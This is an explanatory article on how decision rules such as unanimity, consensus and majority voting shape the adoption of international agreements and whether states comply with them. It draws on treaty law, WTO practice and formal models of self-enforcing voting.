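# Decision rules for adopting international agreements and whether the agreements are implemented

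## How international agreements are adopted and put into effect

International agreements are commitments that states make to one another, usually in a written treaty and sometimes through a decision of an organisation they already belong to. Every negotiation needs a decision rule, which sets how much support a text needs to be adopted. The rule may require every state to vote in favour, require only that no state objects, or let a majority decide. The choice of rule affects what the agreement contains. It also affects whether governments later carry the agreement out, since no world government enforces it and each state has to put it into effect at home.

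States adopt an agreement together, by formally settling its text or taking a decision under it, but each state implements it separately through its own laws, spending and conduct. A dissenter (a state that opposed an adopted decision, or stayed away from its adoption) still controls its own police, budget and parliament. In September 2015, for example, EU interior ministers voted by a large majority to relocate up to 120,000 asylum seekers from Italy and Greece to other member states. Hungary voted against the decision and took in nobody under the scheme.

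### From negotiation to monitoring

The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), in force since 1980, contains much of the law on these steps. Delegations first negotiate a draft. A reluctant state's influence at this stage depends on the decision rule that everyone expects to apply when the text is adopted. Under unanimity or consensus, it can hold up the whole text alone. If a majority will decide, it needs enough allies to keep the others below the required number of votes, and without them it can only bargain for changes.

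Article 9 sets two default rules for adopting a treaty's text. Generally, all the states that took part in drawing up the text must consent to it. At an international conference, two thirds of the states "present and voting" are enough, and the conference can choose a different rule by the same majority. Organisations that adopt treaties in their own assemblies follow their own rules. UN conferences do not normally count an abstention as a vote, so a treaty can be adopted with the support of less than two thirds of the states attending. If 180 states attend and 60 abstain, the treaty needs 80 votes, which is two thirds of the 120 states voting but 44% of those attending.

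This two-thirds rule replaced an older practice of unanimity. *Voting Procedures in United Nations Conferences for the Codification of International Law* (1975) traces the change through the Hague Peace Conferences of 1899 and 1907, which accepted near-unanimity, and a 1930 League of Nations conference, which moved closer to two thirds. When the UN's International Law Commission debated the matter in 1959, one member, François, called unanimity excessive because "it would enable one single State to frustrate the establishment of texts". But the Commission voted 8 to 6 at that stage against including any voting rule for substantive matters in its draft.

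Adopting a treaty settles its text but does not bind any state to its substance. At that point, only the procedural clauses apply, such as those on how states may join and when the treaty takes effect. Signature usually comes next, and if the treaty requires ratification, signing does not bind the state to the substance either. The International Atomic Energy Agency's *Glossary of Select Depositary Terms* explains that such a signature authenticates the text and shows willingness to continue the treaty-making process. Meanwhile, a signatory must refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose, but this duty ends once it makes clear that it does not intend to join.

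A state legally commits itself to a treaty by ratifying it, which means formally consenting to its obligations. According to the United Nations' *Treaty Reference Guide*, the interval before ratification gives governments time to seek approval at home and pass the necessary laws. If a parliament refuses approval, its own state cannot ratify the treaty, but other states ordinarily still can. A state can also ratify with a reservation, a declaration that excludes or changes how certain provisions apply to it. A treaty may forbid reservations, and a reservation must never contradict the treaty's object and purpose.

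The treaty must then enter into force, which makes it legally binding on the states that have ratified it. If the treaty does not specify how this happens, every negotiating state must first consent to be bound. Most multilateral treaties instead require a set number of ratifications, and some also require ratification by a certain category of states. Such a requirement can undo the effect of majority adoption. If two thirds of a conference adopts a treaty that requires ratification by particular named states, any one of those states can prevent it from entering into force.

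Even without a special clause, a state can do similar damage if it is pivotal, meaning that the agreement cannot achieve its purpose without that state's participation. A large state is not necessarily pivotal. Hovi and Sprinz, in *The Limits of the Law of the Least Ambitious Program* (2006), point out that the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases entered into force although the United States had repudiated it. But a treaty can meet the legal requirements for entry into force and still lack the members it needs to solve the problem.

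Articles 26 and 27 of the Vienna Convention require parties to perform a treaty in good faith once it is in force, and bar them from using domestic law to excuse a failure to do so. A ministry can still fail to issue the regulations, or a legislature can withhold the money. Lawyers distinguish implementation from compliance, which means that a state's conduct matches its legal obligation, whatever the reason. If a recession closes a country's factories, the country may comply with an emissions limit without having done anything to implement it.

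Monitoring shows the parties which of them are keeping the agreement, but it does not by itself give anyone the power to correct a violation. IAEA inspectors check that states are not secretly building nuclear facilities, and the agency's 35-member Board of Governors can take a suspected breach to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a response. The Vienna Convention's remedies are modest and often only free more states from the obligation. After a material breach, the other parties may suspend or end the treaty, wholly or in part, if they agree unanimously, and a party that the breach specially affects may suspend it towards the offender.

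A state may also leave a treaty under its withdrawal clause, if there is one, or at any time if all the other parties agree. Without a clause or such agreement, it may withdraw only if the parties meant to allow this or the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw, and it must give at least twelve months' notice.

### New treaties and decisions under existing ones

Article 34 of the Vienna Convention provides that a treaty creates neither obligations nor rights for a third state, meaning one that is not a party, without its consent. Under Article 35, the third state must accept any obligation expressly and in writing. A new treaty adopted by a vote of 150 to 3 therefore binds each of the 153 states only once that state ratifies it. Similarly, unless the treaty provides otherwise, an amending agreement does not bind a party that declines to join it, so two versions of one treaty can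 operate side by side. The main exception is that a treaty rule may bind states outside the treaty if it becomes part of customary international law.

Some treaties give a body the power to make decisions that bind member states. States consent to the procedure when they join, rather than to each decision, and they cannot foresee what decisions will follow. The UN Security Council can issue binding resolutions on security for all UN members, including those that do not sit on it. The EU's treaties let the Council of Ministers decide most questions by qualified majority, so the 2015 relocation decision bound even the governments that had voted against it.

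States know they may be outvoted in an organisation, and they limit that risk when they design it. For example, according to Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026), a self-described rough research note, powerful states expected a majority of smaller states to outvote them in the UN General Assembly, so they made sure that most of what it passed would be non-binding.

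A dissenting state's legal position therefore depends on whether it was outvoted on a treaty it could decline to join or on a decision that bound it as a member. The United States has never joined the International Seabed Authority, which licenses mining of the deep ocean floor, and a state does not violate a treaty by staying out of it. Hungary was already an EU member, so its refusal to comply was a breach. The difference matters in court and for a government's reputation, but it matters less to those who were counting on the state's cooperation, because they go without it in both cases.

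Some scholars expected the pressure of global problems to weaken this reliance on consent. In *The Decay of Consent*, Krisch (2014) looked for signs of this in antitrust, climate change and terrorism financing. Krisch concluded that international law had kept much of its consensual character, but that states were increasingly bypassing it through informal arrangements and unilateral action, which are more hierarchical and depend less on consent.

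### The decision rules

Unanimity requires every member to vote in favour. One vote against defeats the proposal and, on the strict definition, so does one abstention.

Consensus is easier to satisfy because a decision passes without a vote if no member formally objects. A delegation can put its dislike of part of a text on record and still let the text through. In *What Consensus?*, Gould (2016) compared the founding documents of many organisations and found that the meaning of consensus varies beyond this core. The Organization of the Black Sea Economic Cooperation defines it as the absence of any objection that a member presents as an obstacle to the decision. The International Renewable Energy Agency treats consensus as achieved even when two members object. At the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to countries in financial trouble, the chair sums up the "sense of the meeting",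 meaning a position that would win if the directors voted. A state that agrees to work by consensus should therefore find out whether its own objection would block a decision.

A simple majority requires more than half of the votes. A qualified majority requires a larger share, commonly two thirds or three quarters. For example, two thirds of the parties present and voting can add a species to the trade bans of CITES, the convention on trade in endangered species. In the EU Council, a proposal from the European Commission needs the support of 55% of the member states, which must represent 65% of the Union's population.

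Weighted voting gives some members more votes than others, usually in line with money or economic size. A member's power depends on both its share of the votes and the threshold for a decision. The United States held about 17% of the votes in the IMF when Hovi and Sprinz wrote, far short of a majority, but it could block certain decisions alone because they need 85%. Members of the Security Council have equal votes, but a permanent member can also block a resolution alone, since adoption requires the votes of nine of the fifteen members and no veto. Each of these rules determines what counts as a winning coalition, a group of states with enough votes to adopt a decision.

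Under an objection procedure, an outvoted state can exempt itself from the majority's decision by notifying the organisation before a deadline. If it does not object in time, the decision binds it. An objection differs from a reservation mainly in timing. A state makes a reservation when it joins a treaty, and lodges an objection later, after losing the vote on a particular decision.

Many bodies combine several of these rules, which is one reason the rules are hard to count. For example, parties to the 1985 Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer must try to reach consensus on an amendment. Only as a last resort may they adopt it by a three-quarters majority of those present and voting.

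### How common each rule is

The best-known figures for environmental agreements come from the International Regimes Database, which Breitmeier, Young and Zürn compiled. Hovi and Sprinz reprint a table from it that separates the rules in the treaty texts from the rules that states actually used.

| Decision rule | Formal rules (1,634 entries) | Rules in practice (1,291 entries) |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimity | 27% | 21% |
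| Consensus | 20% | 58% |
| Qualified majority | 22% | 8% |
| Simple majority | 3% | 1% |
| Weighted or unweighted voting | 3% | under 1% |
| Right to opt out or file an objection | 10% | 7% |
| No decision rule | 14% | 3% |

Unanimity and consensus together make up 47% of the formal rules and 79% of the practice. Consensus accounts for the whole difference, as strict unanimity is slightly less common in practice than in the formal rules. The three voting categories make up 28% of entries for formal rules and about 10% for practice.

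*Balancing design objectives* (Blake and Payton 2015) classified the voting rules of 266 intergovernmental organisations founded between 1944 and 2005. Forethought summarises the result as about 45% majority voting, 35% unanimity and 20% weighted voting. On these numbers, majority voting is the most common rule among these organisations, whereas only a minority of entries in the environmental table have it, even in their formal rules.

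Most of the gap arises because the two projects counted different things. Blake and Payton gave each organisation a single label, based on the original rule for ordinary substantive decisions in its highest body. The environmental database records rules for separate elements of each regime and allows several for the same element, so its percentages are shares of entries, and a regime with many components counts for more than a simple one. Blake and Payton's organisations also include development banks and commodity bodies, where weighted voting is common (over 70% of the banks in Gould's data use it), while environmental regimes almost never use it.

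Their 45% also covers only formal rules, so it should be compared with the 47% column of the environmental table, not the 79% column. Payton (2010) noted that almost all international organisations have voting rules in their charters, but that many often decide without a vote. A government has little to gain from forcing a vote it expects to lose.

The last difference is in how the studies treat consensus. Blake and Payton count it as unanimity, while Gould's working paper on 219 organisations codes it separately and allows it to appear alongside a voting rule, as it does in the ozone convention. By 2012, more than 40% of Gould's organisations used consensus, and unanimity was the least common rule. The two samples share only 90 organisations, so some of the disagreement may come from which organisations each study counted. In Gould's sample, the share that decide primarily by consensus rises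 from 27% of organisations founded between 1945 and 1989 to 60% of those founded from 1990 to 2012.

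## What each decision rule allows to pass

A higher threshold for adoption protects more governments from decisions they dislike but makes any decision harder to reach. The economists Buchanan and Tullock (1962) analysed this trade-off in *The Calculus of Consent*, a study of how people would choose their voting rules before they knew what they would be voting on.

They divided the costs of a rule into external costs and decision costs. External costs are the losses a member can expect from decisions that others take against its wishes. They fall as the threshold rises and reach zero under unanimity, because each member can then block anything that would harm it. Decision costs are the time and effort needed to reach agreement. They rise with the threshold, most steeply near unanimity, because each remaining holdout knows that the others cannot go ahead without it and can demand a better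 deal. If a decision needs k votes, and E(k) and D(k) are the external and decision costs, the best rule is the k that minimizes E(k) + D(k).

On this reasoning, a threshold of one half has no special status, and the best threshold is higher for decisions that could badly hurt a member than for routine ones. But external costs cover only the harm that decisions do. A veto does not protect a state harmed by the lack of a decision, such as a low-lying island while other countries' emissions continue. Buchanan and Tullock also had in mind groups whose losing members have to accept the result, as taxpayers do. If a government can ignore a vote it has lost, a majority decision harms it less and benefits the winners less.

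### The law of the least ambitious program

Under unanimity, the state that wants the least cooperation has the strongest position. Underdal (1980) set out this idea in *The Politics of International Fisheries Management*, and it became known as the law of the least ambitious program. Underdal assumed that a decision needs the consent of every state it will apply to, and that each government judges proposals only by the gains and losses it expects for itself. Under these assumptions, joint action goes no further than "those measures acceptable to the least enthusiastic party" (quoted in Hovi and Sprinz).

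The law applies to proposals that states consider on their own merits, without payments or trades on other issues. In 1998, Underdal also limited it to pivotal states, because a reluctant state that is not pivotal can stay out but cannot hold the others back.

Suppose five countries each emit 100 units of a pollutant a year and are negotiating a single percentage cut for all of them. One government would vote for a cut of at most 10%, and the others for at most 20%, 30%, 40% and 50%.

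| Votes needed | Largest cut that can pass | Limits of the countries voting against | Total reduction if all five carry it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five of five | 10% | none | 50 units |
| Four of five | 20% | 10% | 100 units |
| Three of five | 30% | 10% and 20% | 150 units |

A rule that requires k votes allows a cut as large as the kth-highest limit. Moving from unanimity to a simple majority triples the cut on paper, but the last column depends on countries carrying out a decision they voted against. The figures are also maximums, since three countries that could pass a 30% cut might settle for 20% to bring in a fourth. Consensus may allow slightly more than unanimity, because a government that would not vote for a 12% cut may not want to be the only one to object.

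Side payments, meaning money or favours that one state gives another in return for its support, can change all of these results. Suppose the three keenest countries would together gain $30 million if the cut rose from 10% to 20%, while the other two would together lose $15 million. The three can pay the other two $20 million, divided to cover each one's loss, so that all five gain and a 20% cut can pass unanimously.

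Payments can also weaken an agreement. When three votes are enough, the country with the 30% limit casts the deciding vote for a 30% cut, and the two more reluctant countries could pay it to hold out for 20%. Under unanimity, the keen countries must pay to win over the reluctant ones, whereas under majority rule the reluctant countries may have to pay to avoid a deeper cut. Under either rule, a government that expects to receive money has a reason to exaggerate its costs, which slows the bargaining.

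Compensation can also go to the allies of the most reluctant state. In the 1980s, the United Kingdom was the least ambitious government in European Community negotiations on pollution from large combustion plants, which required unanimity. Hovi and Sprinz describe how other governments compensated the UK's allies until it had none left. The UK could still have vetoed the directive, but it made concessions instead.

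### Four limits of the law

Hovi and Sprinz accept that Underdal's law fits many negotiations, but give four reasons why cooperation can go further than it implies. The most obvious is that many organisations do not require unanimity. For example, European negotiations on catalytic converters stalled over small cars in the late 1980s, when the Community still required unanimity and a sizeable group of governments resisted the proposal. An ambitious standard became possible after the Community changed to majority voting, although other factors also helped.

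The reversion rule, which determines what happens if no decision is reached, matters as much as the threshold. Underdal assumed that each state would then act alone. In an established organisation, the existing arrangement often continues, so a state with a veto can block the repeal of a measure as well as its adoption. Any permanent member of the UN Security Council could have vetoed the economic sanctions imposed on Iraq after it invaded Kuwait in 1990. Lifting them took another resolution, which any permanent member could also veto to keep the sanctions in place.

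The same reversal can happen without a veto. Removing a species from the CITES trade bans requires two thirds of the votes, as adding one does, so just over a third of the votes can keep a ban in force.

A consensus rule does not protect an arrangement that lapses unless members renew it, because one opponent can block the renewal. The members of the World Trade Organization's Appellate Body, which heard appeals in trade disputes, served fixed terms, and the United States blocked the appointment of successors, which required consensus. *On the Rocks* (Wolfe and Ungphakorn, 2025) reports that the body lost its quorum in December 2019 and its last member in November 2020. By early 2025, 130 WTO members were proposing new appointments and one was opposing them.

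The third limit is that unanimity can protect an ambitious status quo. At the EU's 1996–97 treaty conference, the UK proposed several restrictions on the European Court of Justice, including limits on governments' liability for breaking Community law. This was the least ambitious program at the conference, since it would have reduced the Union's authority. It failed because it had nowhere near unanimous support.

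Even when every member wants to weaken an existing rule, unanimity can favour the one that wants to weaken it least. Suppose three countries are bound by a 50% cut and would prefer 45%, 25% and 10%. The country that prefers 45% would rather keep 50% than fall to 25% or 10%, so it vetoes both. The other two prefer 45% to 50%, so 45% is the only one of the three proposals that all of them will accept.

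The last limit is that the result can depend on the order of voting. In Hovi and Sprinz's example, two states must both agree to any change to the status quo. State A prefers an ambitious reform and state B a modest one, but both would rather have either reform than none, so neither can credibly threaten to reject the other's preferred reform.

If they vote on the ambitious reform first, B vetoes it, knowing that A will then accept the modest reform rather than get nothing. If the modest reform comes first, A vetoes it for the same reason, and B accepts the ambitious reform in the second vote. Whichever reform comes last is adopted, even though the decision rule, the proposals and the preferences are the same in both cases. A chair who controls the agenda could therefore decide the outcome even without a vote of their own. The example depends on the second vote being final, since a state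 that could bring its own proposal back would have less reason to give in.

### Veto players and the joint-decision trap

Two related theories also start from the power to block but lead to different predictions. In *Veto Players*, Tsebelis (2002) defined a veto player as an individual or collective actor whose agreement is needed to change the status quo. Tsebelis was interested in whether a policy can change, whereas Underdal predicted how ambitious a new agreement would be.

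A change is possible only if at least one alternative is better than the status quo for every veto player. Adding another veto player can shrink this set but never enlarge it. The set also tends to shrink as the players' preferred policies move further apart. If several alternatives remain, the player making the proposal can choose its favorite. The theory can also cover several issues at once, such as a treaty's emission limits and its funding, whereas Underdal's law requires a single scale from less to more ambitious. The least ambitious player has no special advantage here unless it prefers the status quo.

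In *The Joint-Decision Trap*, Scharpf (1988) also considered what happens over time, comparing the European Community with West Germany, where the federal government shared many decisions with the regional states. Scharpf identified two conditions for the trap: central decisions depend directly on the agreement of the member governments, and that agreement must be unanimous or nearly so. In a single decision, unanimity ensures that no member ends up worse off than before. But a policy that once suited everyone can become a poor one as circumstances change. If the policy continues by default, one government that prefers it can keep it in place. Members may also have given up the power to deal with the problem on their own.

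Bodies with this combination of rules risk falling into the trap, but not all of them do. Hovi and Sprinz point out that the European Community greatly expanded its environmental policy while unanimity still applied, as with the combustion plants. For the five emitters, Underdal's law gives a 10% cut if they start from nothing. If they already have a 30% cut that continues by default, the other two theories suggest that it will probably stay at 30%, because some countries will veto a lower figure and others a higher one.

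### Why bodies that can vote seek consensus

Organisations that have the right to vote often avoid doing so, even though deciding by consensus gives each member a veto that can obstruct agreement. The UN Charter allows the General Assembly to decide by majority and does not mention consensus, yet the Assembly adopts about three quarters of its resolutions without a vote, according to *Consensus Procedures in International Organizations* (Lockwood Payton, 2010).

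Lockwood Payton argued that both weak and powerful states favour consensus when they expect to lose votes. Developing countries want it in the IMF, where votes depend largely on money. In bodies with one vote per state, developing countries can form a majority, so rich countries press for consensus. At the UN Conference on the Law of the Sea in the 1970s, developing countries had a majority and preferred simple majority voting. The United States, the Soviet Union, Japan and the European Community wanted a more inclusive rule, and powerful states could refuse to take part in a treaty adopted over their objections. In 1974 the conference decided not to vote on matters of substance until two thirds of the delegations agreed that it had exhausted all efforts at consensus.

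The possibility of a vote still influences the talks. Zamora (1980), in *Voting in International Economic Organizations*, described consensus as a kind of informal unanimity in which a lone dissenter can force a vote but cannot kill the proposal. If everyone knows that the vote would go 140 to 10, the ten have little to bargain with unless the majority needs their cooperation afterwards, which it often does. Zamora quotes an earlier scholar, McIntyre, who saw little use in passing disputed measures by weighted vote in agencies that depend on governments to implement them.

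Because of this concern, WTO members almost never vote. The organization's founding treaty, the Marrakesh Agreement, allows them to vote when they cannot reach consensus, but they have done so only once, in July 1995, to admit Ecuador. Wolfe and Ungphakorn call that vote a mistake, since a consensus to admit Ecuador already existed. They explain that governments have to defend WTO decisions at home and often need new laws to carry them out, and that parliaments are less likely to pass those laws if other countries have imposed the decision. When members were deadlocked over choosing a director-general in 1999, they still refused to vote because they feared setting a precedent for larger issues.

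### Power behind a consensus

Formally, each WTO member has the same power to object. Steinberg (2002), in *In the Shadow of Law or Power?*, studied how this worked in practice in the WTO and its predecessor, the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT). When governments bargain on the basis of the legal rules, each can block a result that would leave it worse off, and the gains are roughly equal. When they bargain on the basis of power, large economies use their markets and other sources of influence outside the rules, and the consensus can favour them heavily and may leave some states worse off than before.

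Steinberg found that governments launched rounds of trade talks through law-based bargaining but closed them through power-based bargaining. For example, five developing countries and middle powers held up the start of the Uruguay Round until the United States, the European Community and Japan agreed to renegotiate its agenda. When the round closed in 1994, however, the United States and the European Community planned to join the new WTO and leave the old GATT, so a country that rejected the package stood to lose the old treaty's guarantee of access to their markets.

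On this account, consensus helps powerful states learn from objections what weaker states will accept, and so draft a text that favours their own interests and can still pass. The equal right to object also makes the result more legitimate, so other governments are more likely to carry it out. Gould finds Steinberg's evidence only partly convincing, because the Tokyo Round of the 1970s ended closer to what developing countries wanted, and the Uruguay Round is the clearer example of powerful states deciding the outcome.

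Gould also used a statistical model to test six possible explanations for the spread of consensus since 1990. Five of them did poorly:

- **Powerful members:** US membership made no significant difference.
- **Small size:** organisations with more founding members were, if anything, more likely to use consensus.
- **European norms:** Western European organisations were less likely to use it.
- **Unequal contributions:** banks and funds, which depend heavily on a few states, were also less likely to use it.
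- **Regional membership:** this had no significant effect.

Democracy was the exception. With the other factors held at their averages, the estimated chance that an organisation used consensus rose from 39% when its founders were on average slightly autocratic to 62% when nearly all were strongly democratic. Gould attributes this to secrecy, since elected leaders can accept a compromise abroad and criticise it at home when no vote is recorded.

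The link between democracy and consensus is less certain than the explanation implies. It was significant only at the 10% level in the full model, and reached the usual 5% level after Gould removed the variable for banks and funds. The model also doesn't measure secrecy, so democracies may favour consensus for some other reason. Lockwood Payton's data give slightly more support to the role of powerful states. Of the 18 organisations with a written consensus procedure and a fallback vote, 78% had a major power among their founders, compared with 59% of those with only a voting rule. But the first group was small, and the difference was not statistically significant.

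### WTO members' positions in 2026

WTO members are now discussing whether to change how they make decisions. Naidu (2026) reviewed their submissions in *Reform Proposals on Decision-Making at the WTO*, a paper for the South Centre, an organisation of developing countries. Members endorsed consensus in every submission, but in many they also proposed ways to limit or avoid it.

The mildest proposals would keep the formal veto. The EU, the United Kingdom, China, Australia, Switzerland and the African Group have suggested such measures, including asking objectors to give reasons, using mediation or letting reluctant members opt out. Australia and the EU have also proposed a less strict test for procedural decisions. Australia adds that voting is already lawful when consensus fails.

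The sharpest dispute concerns plurilateral agreements, which only some WTO members join. Adding one to the WTO's rulebook requires consensus among all members, including those it would not bind. Van den Bossche's *In search of consensus on WTO consensus decision making* describes how an objection kept out an investment agreement with 126 parties, 90 of them developing countries. The United States, the EU, the United Kingdom and Argentina want to make such agreements easier to add. India, the African Group and the group of least developed countries defend the present rule.

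Defenders of the consensus rule have the stronger legal position, because any one member can block an amendment to it. Two thirds of the members can send such an amendment to governments for acceptance, but it takes effect only if every member accepts it. A three-quarters majority can adopt binding interpretations of the treaty, but may not use them to get around this requirement.

Some WTO members are looking for ways to proceed without everyone's consent. In October 2026, the United States criticised the WTO's director-general for accepting the deposit of a plurilateral agreement on e-commerce, while the EU defended her right to do so (Trade β Blog, *General Council chair acknowledges WTO reform schedule is ‘overloaded’*, 2026). In August, the ambassador leading the talks on decision-making had described them as a discussion rather than a negotiation (Kanth, *Decision-making track grapples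 with key issues, plurilateral tensions*, 2026). Members are aiming for some result on WTO reform at their next ministerial conference, in 2028.

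## When outvoted states comply

When no authority can force an outvoted government to carry out a decision, its choice depends on what it would lose now by complying and what it would lose later by refusing. Maggi and Morelli (2003), in *Self Enforcing Voting in International Organizations*, modelled this choice to find out which voting rules are self-enforcing, meaning that every member has reason to follow the results without being forced. They found that majority rule can be self-enforcing if members value their future cooperation highly enough. Otherwise, unanimity is the best rule they can sustain.

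### How the model works

An organisation has N members and considers one proposal for joint action in each round, with no fixed end. Each member receives a benefit B if all N act, and no benefit if even one stays out. In Maggi and Morelli's example, an economic union raises its common external tariff, and a single member that keeps the old tariff may undo the effect for everyone.

Acting has a cost, which is low for some members (θL) and high for others (θH), with θL < B < θH. A low-cost member gains B − θL from the action and supports it, while a high-cost member loses θH − B and opposes it. Each member knows only its own cost, so the members vote to find out how many are in favour. Costs change at random from round to round, and every member has the same chance of a low one, so no member can tell which side it will be on next time.

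If k members have low costs, the supporters gain k(B − θL) in total and the opponents lose (N − k)(θH − B). The gains at least match the losses once the number of supporters reaches the efficient quota:

q* = ⌈N(θH − B)/(θH − θL)⌉

The brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. Governments that do not know their future costs would all choose this quota if a court could enforce the results. The quota equals unanimity only when supporters gain very little from acting.

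Without a court, members also have to consider what the organisation is worth to them. U(q) is the net gain a member expects per round, before it knows its cost, if all members act whenever at least q of them vote in favour. The discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1, is the value today of one unit of benefit in the next round. A unit two rounds away is worth δ², and so on, so a gain of one unit in every future round is worth δ/(1 − δ) today. δ is higher when members are patient, when governments are stable and so expect to be in office for later rounds, and when decisions are frequent, so that the next round comes sooner.

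A high-cost member that refuses to act saves θH − B in the current round. In the model, its refusal ends all cooperation for good, so it loses U(q) in every later round. It therefore complies with a vote it has lost if

θH − B ≤ [δ/(1 − δ)]U(q).

Unanimity does not have to meet this condition, because no member ever has to act against its wishes.

### An example with five members

Suppose N = 5, B = 1, θL = 0.5 and θH = 1.7, and each member independently has a 70% chance of a low cost. A supporter then gains 0.5 from an action and an opponent loses 0.7. The quota formula gives 5 × 0.7/1.2 ≈ 2.92, so q* = 3.

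| Members in favour | Probability | Total net gain if all five act |
|---|---|---|
| Five | 16.8% | 2.5 |
| Four | 36.0% | 1.3 |
| Three | 30.9% | 0.1 |
| Two or fewer | 16.3% | negative |

Multiplying each gain by its probability, adding the results and dividing by five gives U(3) ≈ 0.184 for majority rule. Under unanimity, only the first row counts, so U(5) ≈ 0.084. Majority rule more than doubles the value of membership, but it requires outvoted members to accept a loss of 0.7, almost four rounds' worth of gains. They will comply only if δ is at least about 0.79. Future cooperation is worth 1.65 to each member at δ = 0.9, so outvoted members comply, but it is worth only 0.43 at δ = 0.7, so an outvoted member refuses and the joint action fails.

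In the model, a four-fifths threshold makes compliance harder to sustain, even though it outvotes fewer governments and does so less often. The one remaining dissenter still loses 0.7, while the value of membership falls slightly, to U(4) ≈ 0.178, because the members now pass up some worthwhile actions. The required δ therefore rises to about 0.80. The same happens at every quota between q* and unanimity, because outvoted governments are just as tempted to refuse and have less future cooperation to lose. If q* is not self-enforcing, no higher quota short of unanimity will be either.

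This result depends on treating the proposal as fixed. In a real negotiation, drafters who face a higher threshold can soften the text to win more votes, which may also reduce the loss to states that still oppose it. An intermediate threshold could then improve compliance through an effect that the model leaves out.

### Preferences, stakes and payments

Maggi and Morelli found that majority rule is easier to sustain when members have similar preferences. Suppose the five members have the same cost in half of all rounds and independent costs, as before, in the other half. The advantage of majority rule over unanimity halves, from 0.10 to 0.05 per round, because members would often agree anyway. But membership under majority rule is now worth 0.267 per round, so members have more to lose by ending cooperation, and the required δ falls to about 0.72.

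Higher stakes have the opposite effect. At δ = 0.85, future cooperation in the original example is worth about 1.04, enough to make a member accept a loss of 0.7 but not a loss of 1.5 on a rare, more sensitive question. An organisation in this position does best with majority rule for routine matters and unanimity for sensitive ones. The EU follows this pattern, requiring unanimity for foreign policy and the admission of new members. However, governments might also insist on a veto over sensitive matters simply because they fear being outvoted, as Buchanan and Tullock's theory implies, so the EU's rules fit either explanation.

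Payments to the losing side can make up a small shortfall. At δ = 0.77, future cooperation is worth about 0.62, slightly less than the loss of 0.7. Each outvoted member complies if the supporters promise to pay it 0.09 afterward. With three supporters and two opponents, each supporter pays 0.06.

The supporters' promise to pay must be self-enforcing too, since nobody can make them pay once they have what they want. If δ is very low, they will not pay, and unanimity is again the best rule. The payments must also be small enough that supporters are not tempted to pose as opponents.

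Maggi and Morelli also model an organisation that can admit new members. Because it can reject applicants, new applications never make it less valuable, so an organisation that can sustain majority rule has no reason to return to unanimity. They cite the EU and the International Standards Organization as bodies that moved from unanimity to majority voting, and could hardly think of any that went the other way.

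### Testing the assumptions

The threat to end all cooperation is severe but not very credible, because carrying it out would hurt every member and they would all gain by starting again. In particular, they could return to unanimity, which needs no enforcement. A member that refused to comply would then lose only the difference between U(3) and U(5), about 0.10 per round. Because cooperation would be easier to resume, refusal would be harder to deter, and the required δ would rise from 0.79 to 0.88.

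Maggi and Morelli suggest expelling the offender instead, so that the other members can carry on with little loss. This could work against an ordinary member, but the others would lose too much by expelling a pivotal state.

The assumption that members do not know which side they will be on in future votes matters even more. Suppose one of the five supports only half of all proposals, while the others still support 70%. Under majority rule, its expected gain falls from 0.184 to about 0.001 per round, so it would almost never comply with a decision it opposed. If it supports only 30%, the gain becomes a loss of 0.18, and it will not comply however patient it is. Majority voting is therefore hardest to sustain when the same states expect to lose repeatedly, for example because their economies depend on the activity that the others want to restrict.

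Caro-Burnett (2020), in *Optimal Voting Rules for International Organizations*, dropped the remaining assumption, that all members are equal. The model keeps the random sides and the permanent punishment but lets countries differ in how much they gain and lose. If countries are patient enough, fixed voting weights can produce the efficient result. If they are less patient, the best rule gives more influence to the countries most tempted to refuse, and the weights change with the issue. For all-or-nothing actions, such a rule can improve on unanimity only if some countries need less patience than others to comply with the efficient rule, because those countries can give up some influence and still have reason to comply.

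Caro-Burnett also allowed members to carry out an action in part, which helps even when all members are equal. In the five-member example with δ = 0.7, outvoted members refuse to take the full action. But they would accept about 42% of it after a divided vote if everyone took the full action after a unanimous one. Membership would then be worth 0.126 per round, compared with 0.084 under strict unanimity. A majority may therefore achieve more by moderating its decisions than by insisting on everything it has the votes for.

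Caro-Burnett used the model to explain why the UN Security Council combines permanent members with elected ones who rotate. One example has a founder with a veto, two countries that lose 5 from an unwanted action, and three that lose 3. When the founder does not use its veto, each country that would lose 5 has a 76% chance of a council seat, compared with 49% for each that would lose 3, because countries with more to lose need a say more often to stay cooperative.

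The model only loosely matches the real Security Council. Its choice of council members depends on who supports the action under discussion, whereas the real Council's elected members serve for two years and vote on many issues.

### When opponents can fight a decision

In these models, a dissenter can only refuse to take part, but real governments can also spend money to defeat a decision or punish its supporters. *Abiding by the Vote* (Schneider and Slantchev, 2013) gives the example of a dispute over genetically modified crops. After the EU restricted them, its imports of American modified maize fell from $211 million in 1997 to $0.5 million in 2005. The United States threatened to cut off aid to African countries unless they dropped their own restrictions. The EU paid for projects in Africa to offset the possible loss of aid and threatened to ban farm products from countries that used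 modified crops.

In Schneider and Slantchev's model, each member has one unit of resources, which it can spend for or against an action or keep for itself. The action succeeds if spending in favour exceeds spending against by at least the action's cost. Their main example has 20 members and an action that costs 11 units. If it succeeds, each supporter gains 3 units and each opponent loses 3, so acting raises total welfare when at least 12 members are in favour. In a single round, even with voting, there is no equilibrium in which the action is certain to go ahead unless all 20 members support it.

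Repeated dealings make two solutions possible. In a coalition of the willing, only members that voted in favour pay. A member that supports an action can therefore vote against it and benefit without paying, and nobody can prove that it voted dishonestly. This temptation is stronger when the other members are more likely to support the action, and the organisation may then have to raise its quota above 12 to keep members honest.

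If every member pays, supporters have no reason to hide their views, and the quota can stay at 12. But opponents must then help pay for something they dislike. Both arrangements rely on the threat to end cooperation, and in the example they work only if members are very patient. δ must be close to 1 when each member has a 40% chance of supporting an action, and it must stay above 0.8 until that chance reaches 75%.

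Members can avoid this requirement by paying a neutral agent before they know what they will be voting on. The agent carries out the action if enough members vote for it, and otherwise returns the money minus a fee. This works at any δ because governments give up much of their ability to resist before they know whether they will want to.

It requires large contributions, however, because the agent must be able to overcome any remaining opposition. With a quota of 12 and a fee of 0.5% of each member's resources, every member must contribute about 68% of its resources, which gives the agent about 13.5 units to spend. The agent needs 11 for the action and 2.5 to match what eight opponents could still spend against it. Contributing only enough for the action would take 55% from each member.

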